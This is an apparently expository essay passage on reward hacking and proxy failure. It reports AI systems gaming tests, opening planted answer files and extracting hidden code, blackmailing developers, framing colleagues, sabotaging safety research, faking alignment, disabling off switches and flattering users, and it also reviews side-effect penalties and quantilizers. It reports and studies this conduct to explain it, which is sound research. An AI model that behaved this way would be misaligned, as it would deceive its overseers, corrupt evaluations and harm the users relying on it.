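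In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt varied the abilities of AI agents in several simulated environments. Some agents had larger networks, trained for longer, controlled their actions more finely or had a clearer view of their surroundings. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the weaker ones.

In some environments, once an agent's ability passed a threshold, its behavior changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply. Suppose a program controls the heating in a shop and gets a reward when the thermometer shows 20 degrees. If it can only adjust the radiators, it will heat the shop. If it can also operate a robot arm, it may learn to hold the thermometer against a radiator, leaving the shop cold.

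Tests of weaker programs would give no warning of this, because those programs would not move the thermometer at all. Pan and his co-authors therefore suggested that developers look for unusual behaviour directly, and offered some simple detectors for others to improve.

The two results are compatible because the extra ability helped the systems in different ways. A larger chatbot in the experiments by Gao and colleagues wrote better answers but did not search any harder for the proxy's mistakes. Pan's agents had longer training and finer control, which more directly help a system find and exploit a mistake. Gao and colleagues also compared only two sizes of chatbot, too few to establish a trend.

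A more recent comparison suggests that the type of training also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often AI agents exploit flaws in tasks that require software tools. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9 per cent of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of ways to test AI systems, compares this with 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, the model that was trained with reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero. The survey calls the comparison only suggestive because it involves one family of models.

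A system must be able to find a shortcut before it can take one, but results from the same benchmark suggest that ability alone does not determine whether it will. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks and exploited none of the flaws. GPT-4o completed fewer tasks, 79.5 per cent, and exploited flaws in 0.9 per cent of cases.

### Anthropic's study of models that learned to cheat

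In the experiments described so far, researchers examined whether a system misses the goal of its task. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues examined what else changes when a model learns to cheat. They trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks similar to those developers use in ordinary training. A model earned a reward if its program passed automatic tests, but a program could pass some of the tests without solving the problem. The researchers told the models about some ways to do this so that the models would learn to use them.

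*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how the models, after learning to cheat on the tests, also began to misbehave in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, tried to escape oversight, sabotaged research on AI safety and pretended to share their developers' values. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

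MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several remedies. The most reliable, known as "inoculation prompting", was to tell the model in its training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat on the tests, but its misbehaviour did not spread beyond them.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, which anyone can download. They took 103 programming problems and altered the tests to require wrong answers. A model could still pass by ending its program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test questions and returning the required answers. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on a version of the tasks where these tricks did not work.

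They then averaged each model's scores on ten measures of misbehaviour. Eight scores came from simulated conversations in which another AI system probed the model and graded its behaviour. The other two came from scenarios that they ran 100 times each. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. In the other, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to give the model more to do.

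By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their average misbehaviour scores, where higher is worse, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five separate training runs. The scores combine grades with frequencies, so 0.25 does not mean a model misbehaved in a quarter of its conversations. Models that had permission to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

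Jose and Stastny confirmed both of Anthropic's main findings in a different model. But they mention another replication from 2026, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from giving permission. The remedy may therefore not work for every model.

### Changing what a model says about cheating

Jose and Stastny tested whether developers could give a model advance permission to reward hack, so that the permission would still work in later training the developers did not control. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests, and trained the model on them. At first this seemed to work. The model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, defended its view in debates and was more approving of its own attempts to cheat.

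Then they trained it on the programming tasks, and it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores in four training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than the other five scores. There are 126 ways to choose four scores out of nine, so chance alone would make its scores the four highest only one time in 126.

Even before the model learned to cheat, the documents made it more likely to misbehave in the blackmail scenario. Leaving that scenario out did not change the main result. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and other bad behaviour.

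Documents were more successful at creating a new connection. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical views, the model adopted those views after it learned to cheat. In both experiments the model appeared to accept what the documents said, so a developer who only asked it questions would have expected both to succeed.

### Whether the models acquired new ends

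These experiments are some of the best evidence that pursuing a measure can change the pursuer. Models trained on the version without loopholes did not get worse in the same way, so the cause was learning to cheat, not practising programming. The new behaviour also appeared where the old goal was absent. Framing a colleague could not help a model acting as a trading assistant pass a programming test, so the model was not just using a new method to reach the old goal. By contrast, the evidence about English hospital managers could not rule out that only their methods had changed.

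But the models may not have acquired a new *goal*. Language models learn from human writing, in which characters who cheat often do other bad things too, so training a model to cheat may lead it to imitate the rest of such a character's behaviour. This would explain why permission made such a difference. A model with permission used the same tricks and earned the same reward, but using them no longer implied that it was playing a villain.

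On this explanation, whether pursuing the score changed the model's dispositions depended on what the model had learned to associate with its way of pursuing it. This is quite different from the process Wundt described, in which people experience an unplanned effect of their actions and come to want it. Nothing in the models' training rewarded blackmail, so they did not learn that it was rewarding.

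The scenarios were also artificial. The blackmail and trading scenarios, which Jose and Stastny adapted from earlier studies, each gave the model an opportunity for misconduct, and a model may respond to such a story differently than it would act in a real company. If a model had a lasting new goal, it should pursue that goal in many different situations, even when it had to give up something else to do so. The ten measures show a broad tendency to behave badly, but not what, if anything, the models were trying to achieve. I would call this a change in how the models tend to behave, and I consider the claim that they have new goals plausible but unproven.

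In other experiments, the reward itself seems to become the goal. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from August 2026 in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained agents on tasks with loopholes. In later simulations, these agents attacked other organisations' computer systems to get higher rewards. They look more like a teacher who has come to care about the scores themselves, because the same goal, higher reward, explains their behaviour both in training and in the simulations.

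### How often current models take a planted shortcut

CheatBench, which Phan and colleagues developed at the Center for AI Safety in September 2026, is the broadest test of this kind so far. It gives AI agents difficult tasks in ten categories and makes clear that they should do the work honestly. The tasks also contain clues to an easier way of completing them. In one task, an agent must work out where a photograph comes from by looking at it, but the image file points to another file with the exact coordinates. Opening that file counts as cheating, though noticing the clue does not.

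The overall cheating rates of nine current agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ranged from 11.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. The table gives percentages for some of the categories.

| Category | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical research | 62 | 90 | 98 |
| Routine calculation | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Creative writing | 0 | 35 | 100 |
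| Professional work for clients | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Software engineering | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Average of all ten | 11 | 47 | 78 |

The averages combine very different scores. More than half of Claude Opus 5.5's total comes from mathematics, where cheating means opening a planted file that supposedly contains a proof. Without that category, its average would be below 6 per cent. One of the ten scores measures how far an agent shifts its probability estimate towards what the user seems to believe, rather than how often it cheats.

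Some agents cheated even though they had just written that they should not. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, had to design a protein to show its abilities to a manager. After a checking program rejected seven designs, the model found a colleague's work and reasoned that copying it would misrepresent its abilities. In the next step, it opened the colleague's file. Jose and Stastny's experiment also showed that what a model says about cheating poorly predicts what it does.

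Phan and colleagues found that adding an instruction such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating considerably but did not stop it. One agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more when reminded to submit its own work. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty did not cheat less than the others.

Small changes in the set-up could greatly affect how often models cheated. An earlier chess test asked agents to beat the best chess programs. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask agents to show their ability against other players instead, cheating fell sharply. The original wording may have suggested that using a chess program was allowed. The rate of cheating also varied with the software that connects a model to its tools. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 per cent of cases with Meta's own software and in 96.6 per cent with a general-purpose alternative.

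The benchmark gives some support to the idea that more capable agents cheat more. Two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the clues than three newer models did and acted on fewer of the clues they found. But GPT-5 cheated on 95 per cent of the photograph tasks and every time it had to factorise a number. Claude Opus 5.5, which is more than a year newer, cheated much less than GPT-5 in most of the categories where both have results. More capable models therefore do not necessarily cheat more, although Phan and colleagues point out that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

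### Why the rates differ so much

*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests agents on machine-learning tasks in which the data contain a planted flaw. For instance, some examples in the final test may be near-copies of ones the agent has already seen, so a program can score well by recognising them without learning anything useful. Rates of reward hacking ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and five of the seven agents exceeded 50 per cent. In half the runs, the researchers told the agents not to rely on methods that would fail on new data, but this did not reliably help.

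Claude Opus 4.5 had a reward hacking rate of zero in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, while the next version had the highest rate in *BAITBENCH*. Anthropic may have changed something between the two versions, but differences between the benchmarks' tasks probably explain most of the gap. Even within *BAITBENCH*, the rate was 82.5 per cent for one type of task and 16.3 per cent for another. In the second type, agents often read the answers to the final test, but this counted as reward hacking only if it affected the work they submitted.

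*EvalSafetyGap* therefore warns against combining such figures into one rate. It recommends that researchers report what opportunities an agent had, how many times they ran the test, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a model that scores 20 per cent in one test is more or less honest than a model that scores 50 per cent in another.

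A high rate also does not always mean a worse result for the user. An agent that opens the file with the coordinates will report the photograph's correct location, and it fails only because the task was meant to test whether it could find the location by itself. An agent that exploits a flaw in its data does more direct harm, because it delivers a program that will not work on new examples.

### From planted shortcuts to ordinary work

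Experiments can show causes more clearly than any collection of stories about misbehaving chatbots, because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Jose and Stastny changed whether a trick worked, and Phan and colleagues changed one sentence about chess.

The same control makes experiments a poor guide to how often users encounter cheating. In a simplified form,

share of tasks with cheating = share with an opportunity × share of opportunities taken

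CheatBench estimates only the last of these quantities, because it plants an opportunity in almost every task. If we take GPT-6 Astra's average of 47 per cent at face value and suppose that one ordinary task in a hundred offers a similar shortcut, it would cheat in about 0.5 per cent of tasks. If one task in five does, the figure would be over 9 per cent. An agent may also take a different share of its opportunities in ordinary work, where people word their requests differently and give it different tools. Finding out would require records of what people ask agents to do and what the agents do in response.

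## Attempts to limit effects nobody specified

Developers can forbid a shortcut once they have noticed it, but side effects are harder to forbid because developers would have to list them in advance. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot whose shortest path leads through a vase. Developers could add a penalty for broken vases, but it wouldn't stop the robot from breaking a lamp in the next room. A ban on all irreversible changes would be too strict, because a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette.

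They propose a general penalty instead. At each step the robot receives

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where the baseline is a state of the world used for comparison, d measures how far the current state departs from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A robot would then break eggs, because the omelette is worth a lot, but walk round the vase, because breaking it saves only a second. If a general penalty worked, designers could protect some of the features that a proxy omits without having to list them.

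### Counting the options an action destroys

The simplest version of d depends only on whether the robot can still get back to the baseline. This has an obvious flaw. A robot that has broken one vase already has the maximum penalty, so it loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore defined *relative reachability*, which is the average loss of access to all possible states:

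d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(ρ(s′, x) − ρ(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, N is the number of possible states, and ρ(s, x) measures how easily the robot can reach state x from s. In the simplest case, ρ is 1 if the robot can ever reach x and 0 if it cannot.

In an invented example, a robot in a room with eight squares has to reach the square marked "goal". The room also contains a box, which the robot can push but not pull.

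| Left | Right |
|---|---|
| robot | empty |
| box | empty |
| goal | empty |
| corner | empty |

The quickest way is to push the box down twice, which leaves it in the corner for good. Walking round the box takes four moves. The box can only slide along the left wall, so it has four possible positions, and the robot can stand on any of the other seven squares, which makes 28 states. After one push the robot can still reach all 28, because it can walk round and push the box back up. After the second push it can reach only seven, so the penalty rises from 0 to 21/28, or 0.75, whereas walking round the box incurs no penalty.

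Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent some auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. Dividing by SCALE makes the units of the auxiliary goals irrelevant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

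Suppose the robot in the room has two auxiliary goals, to move the box to the top left square and to reach the bottom right square itself. Each goal is worth 0.99ⁿ if it takes n moves. Just before the second push, doing nothing would leave the box goal seven moves away, counting the wasted move, so it is worth about 0.93. The push reduces this to zero. The other goal's value rises from 0.96 to 0.97. The penalty is therefore about 0.94, the scale is 1.89, and the ratio is 0.50. Every other move on either route has a ratio of about 0.01.

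| Route | Sum of penalty ÷ scale | Reward of 1, less the penalty at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box twice | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Walk round it | 0.04 | 0.97 |

The robot walks around the box, although nobody told it to keep boxes out of corners. But if its only auxiliary goal had been to reach the bottom right square, it would have pushed the box, because the penalty would have been about 0.02 for pushing and 0.04 for walking.

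In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, each auxiliary goal assigned a random number to every state. Nearly all such goals depend on where the box is, and five were enough. The penalty is meant to keep the world in a condition where designers who notice a mistake can still change the proxy and get what they wanted.

### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline mattered more than the choice of formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt under both relative reachability and AUP, because the starting state can't be reached again once the customer eats the sushi.

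The baseline could instead be the world if the agent had never acted. In another grid, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Under most penalties that used this baseline, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent. An agent with no penalty nearly always left the vase safe, so the penalty caused the damage.

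Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the reason to put the vase back on the belt. But an agent that places a vase on the belt does no visible damage until later, so the comparison has to look several steps ahead. Doing nothing may also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot driving a car with coffee in it along a winding road. If the robot did nothing, the car would crash and spill the coffee, so the robot gets no penalty for spilling it.

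Designers also have to choose whether to penalise only losses of ability or gains as well. An agent loses no ability by disabling its off switch, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. Penalising gains does, but it also discourages improvements people might want. Turner and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in five grids. The version of relative reachability they used counted only losses and compared the world with one where the agent had never acted.

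| What the agent should do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the box out of the corner | no | yes | yes |
| Avoid bumping into a person | no | yes | yes |
| Leave the off switch alone | no | no | yes |
| Leave the rescued vase off the belt | yes | no | yes |
| Let a pallet reach a person | yes | yes | yes |

The researchers built or chose these small grids to expose faults they already knew about. The successful AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without such a model disabled the off switch. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their choices of baseline and deviation. The results show that an agent can avoid an unlisted side effect, but also that a penalty that seems sensible can create new ones.

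### A larger test in SafeLife

SafeLife is a video game based on the Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for creating or removing certain cells. It can disturb other patterns just by walking near them, and the damage may spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presented the game as a benchmark for methods of avoiding side effects. It said that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

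In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress the agent's view into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent had no instructions about green cells. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

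| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | slightly higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, one goal chosen without any knowledge of green cells reduced the damage in all four tasks. Turner and colleagues suspect this happened because destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve. This limits the reach of models in which cutting a neglected feature always frees resources for the proxy. Where most goals need the same things, an agent that preserves its ability to achieve other goals will protect some features its designer forgot.

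However, between a quarter and three-quarters of the damage remained. The researchers tested agents in their training environments, and agents generally did more damage when they had to learn more environments. A moderate increase in λ made the agent more cautious, and a larger one made it stop moving.

### When every action has distant effects

SafeLife ends after a limited number of steps, but in the real world effects can continue for much longer, and even a trip to the shops may change who is born. This is a problem for any penalty that counts differences between states, as it was for consequentialists. Once a robot has moved, it can reach almost none of the exact states that would have followed if it had stood still. The relative reachability penalty would be close to its maximum for nearly every action, so it could not be used to tell breaking a vase from stepping to the left.

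In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues also tested an agent that lost points for every cell that differed from its starting state. The agent kept side effects low in the three tasks where little changed on its own. In the task where cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) should cope better with unpredictable effects, because its Q-values are averages over possible futures. Effects that are as likely to help an auxiliary goal as to hinder it cancel out before the formula takes the absolute value. But this means AUP protects people only from effects the agent can predict. If the agent learns to predict more effects, those effects no longer cancel. An action that makes 500 goals slightly easier and 500 slightly harder gets the same penalty as one that makes all 1,000 slightly harder. Doing nothing always gets a penalty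 of zero, even if the agent stands by while someone chokes. The paralysis argument concludes that people should sit still for much the same reason.

### What researchers have tried with language-model agents

The experiments in grids and SafeLife, from 2018 to 2020, used agents that learned a single game. Language-model agents send emails and edit files, and nobody can list every state they might reach.

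*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) kept AUP's formula but replaced the Q-values with scores from weaker AI models that review each proposed action. In a test with 300 programming problems, a coding agent sometimes had secret instructions to insert a security flaw. Without the penalty, 55 per cent of the accepted solutions had a flaw and 29 per cent solved the problem. With the penalty, the method met its 5 per cent target for flaws, but only 14 per cent of the solutions solved the problem. Always choosing the agent's most minimal attempt would have solved 12 per cent. The test involved deliberate sabotage, so it doesn't show how well the formula prevents accidental side effects.

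*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a system called POLAR that blocks actions which are hard to undo. It also describes a common standard for connecting models to tools, which lets a tool's maker label it "read-only" or "destructive". Under the standard, these labels are only hints. Someone still has to write them, and they can't cover everything that matters. For example, sending an email to the wrong person destroys nothing but can't be undone.

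*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked for actions the user had not authorised, such as changing the wrong entry. These violations occurred in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 38.8 per cent for ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4 per cent across the other kinds of task. Among models that completed about the same share of tasks, some committed up to 4.7 times as many violations as others, so an agent's completion rate is a poor indicator of how often it takes unauthorised actions. Every task contained a trap, so the figures do not show how often violations happen in ordinary office work.

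### Choosing at random from the better plans

A designer could limit how unusual the system's choices are instead of measuring their side effects. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this in a paper on "quantilizers". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes her example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A maximiser would choose whichever plan earns the most. A *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

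Suppose an education authority collects the timetables of 1,000 ordinary head teachers, ranks them by predicted test scores and picks one at random from the top 50. Here q is 5 per cent. If two of the 1,000 timetables would seriously harm the pupils, at worst both are in the top 50, so the chance of picking a harmful one is at most 4 per cent. That is 20 times the 0.2 per cent chance of picking one at random from all 1,000. A maximiser that could design any timetable might always choose a harmful one.

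The general bound follows in two steps. Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and let h(a) be its harm, which is never negative. The quantilizer keeps a set T of top-ranked actions with total probability q, and divides each of their probabilities by q so that they add up to one. Its expected harm is

Σ over T of (p(a)/q) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ over all actions of p(a) × h(a)

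The inequality holds because adding the discarded actions back cannot reduce the total harm. A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even for kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

The bound is useful only if the original harm is small enough to be tolerable after it is multiplied. It also covers only one decision at a time. If harm depends on two decisions together, and the system makes each with q at 5 per cent, the factor can be 20 × 20 = 400. *When to use quantilization* notes that Taylor's setting also assumes hidden effects are only costs. Suppose half of the timetables have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden cost of 10. The average hidden effect is zero, but the quantilizer might choose only from the costly half. The bound on harm still holds, but it doesn't account for the lost benefits.

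### Staying close to a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning, starting from a reference policy such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. They define reward hacking more strictly than usual: it occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the school example, if the reference is no test practice, eight hours of practice a week would be reward hacking but six would not.

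One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the other traffic. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But the trained cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the correlation in normal traffic did not reveal the problem.

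Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much true reward is safe if the new policy stays close to the old one. They measure the distance by

χ² = Σ μ(x)²/μ₀(x) − 1

where μ₀(x) and μ(x) are how often the old and new policies find themselves in situation x and take a particular action there. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an uncorrelated error. By a standard inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Therefore

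true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy is normally distributed. Choosing from the top fifth raises the proxy by 1.40 standard deviations, and the formula guarantees a true gain of 0.25. Choosing from the top tenth raises the proxy by 1.76, but the error term is 1.8, so the formula no longer guarantees a gain. The true gain would still be about 1.4 if the two rewards were jointly normal, but the formula is more cautious because it covers the worst possible error.

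Using χ² also addresses the problem Kwa and colleagues found with the usual KL penalty. In the example of the chatbot with heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence was only about 0.15, but the χ² divergence would be about 100,000, because χ² grows with the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, while KL grows with the logarithm of that ratio.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five settings. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The usual penalty compares the actions the policies choose, and the new one also compares the situations they reach.

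| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
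| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The insulin results show why it helps to compare situations. The proxy in this simulation included the price of insulin, so the trained policy gave slightly less each time. Each dose was close to the usual one, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

For the chatbot, the gap between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between training runs under the KL penalty. The researchers also used a large reward model in place of people's judgement of the chatbot, and they did not train the chatbot on that model's scores because they found it could be hacked too. In the pandemic simulation, even the best penalty recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved. All these figures are for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, and they needed the true reward to identify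 it.

### What the designer still has to know

Each of these methods works without a list of side effects but requires other knowledge. Relative reachability needs a way to divide the world into states. If the states do not record whether the vase is chipped, the agent is not penalised for chipping it. Weighting every state equally is also a value judgement, and a strange one, since people care far more about some states than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, which brings back part of the original problem.

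AUP needs auxiliary goals that depend on the things people care about. Random goals worked in small grids, where they depended on everything, but a robot could hurt someone's feelings without affecting its ability to do anything else. Turner's team mention that the state in which people have left the world also gives information about what they care about. If a room contains intact vases, people have probably taken care not to break them. This reasoning, like Chesterton's fence, fails where the present arrangement is an accident or an injustice. Both penalties also need a baseline against which to measure change. It could be the world as it was, as it would have been if the agent had never acted, or as it would be if the agent stopped now. The choice depends on which changes people are content to let happen.

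Quantilizers and the χ² penalty require less information about values than about behaviour. Someone has to supply a distribution of actions whose average harm is tolerable, and a system that never leaves this distribution cannot find a solution that nobody would have tried. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty also requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under normal behaviour. People could estimate it by judging a sample of ordinary cases, which is easier than judging every case an optimiser might invent. The estimate has the same role as the angle in the early-stopping rule, and overestimating the correlation makes the penalty too weak.

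A reference policy also includes whatever harm is already normal. If every head teacher in the country has cut music lessons, a quantilizer that learns from their timetables will cut music lessons too.

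## Reports on AI systems in use and under evaluation

When a new version of an AI system behaves badly, its developer can sometimes go back to the old one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The company finished releasing an update on Friday 25 April, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which AI researchers call "sycophancy".

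### How a popular update went wrong

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks happened. OpenAI wanted a model that was useful to people and followed the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. The proxy was a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on whether users clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" on ChatGPT's answers.

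OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including some to the way the model used its memory of past conversations, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Some invented numbers show how this is possible. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If approval has weight w, the total scores are

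honest answer: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer wins once w is greater than 0.5. If three changes each add 0.2 to w, the honest answer still wins after any two of them but loses after all three, so someone who tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that user feedback from thumbs ratings "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It does not report a comparison with a version trained without those ratings, which could have shown how much difference they made, and it gives no figures for how sycophantic the old and new versions were. The episode is probably a case of proxy failure, since the company judged the new model worse than the one it replaced, but the size of the decline is unknown.

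The tests before the release mostly looked good. The model did well on fixed sets of questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. However, OpenAI judged these users' reactions partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. People who reward flattery when their ratings are used for training will also reward it in a test, so this test was a poor check on the effect of adding those ratings. No test specifically measured sycophancy.

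Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so they had foreseen this kind of failure, but evidently not that this update would cause it. The testers' unease looks important in hindsight, but to judge how much weight it deserved, we would need to know how often testers felt the same way about updates that turned out well.

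*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation a few days earlier, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would probably help, but long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, because people can be happy for years with advice that harms them. OpenAI's later promise to block a release if testers have serious concerns, even when the numbers look good, seems more useful because it relies on a different kind of evidence.

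### Measuring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit research group, tried to measure how good OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol was at software work. METR's usual measure is the "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

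METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to find out what the model could do, and used success on a set of tasks as a proxy. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended on how it scored these attempts.

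| Detected cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (attempt discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

For a person, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years.

The estimates differ so much because METR has to extrapolate once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, and its success rate falls by a fixed number of points each time the task length doubles. If it falls by 10 points, it reaches 50 per cent after three doublings, so the horizon is 8 hours. If it falls by 5 points, the horizon is 64 hours, and if by 3 points, 1,024 hours. Yet on 16-hour tasks, the model with the 64-hour horizon would succeed 60 per cent of the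 time and the model with the 1,024-hour horizon 68 per cent. METR's method is more complicated but has the same weakness, so a few attempts at long tasks can change the estimate greatly.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure treats a model that took a shortcut as unable to do the task, which may be wrong. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Any cheating that METR missed would count as success under every rule, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

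METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. METR based this on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable best guess, but a trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model departs from it, and a model that cheats in METR's tests may have cheated in others.

METR has a standard rule for scoring cheating because it had foreseen that models would cheat. The choice of rule hardly matters when cheating is rare, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the choice changed the estimate by a factor of about 24 or more. It is less clear why the model cheated so often. METR thinks the wording of tasks and instructions can affect the rate of cheating, and its evaluation focused on what the model could do rather than what it tended to do.

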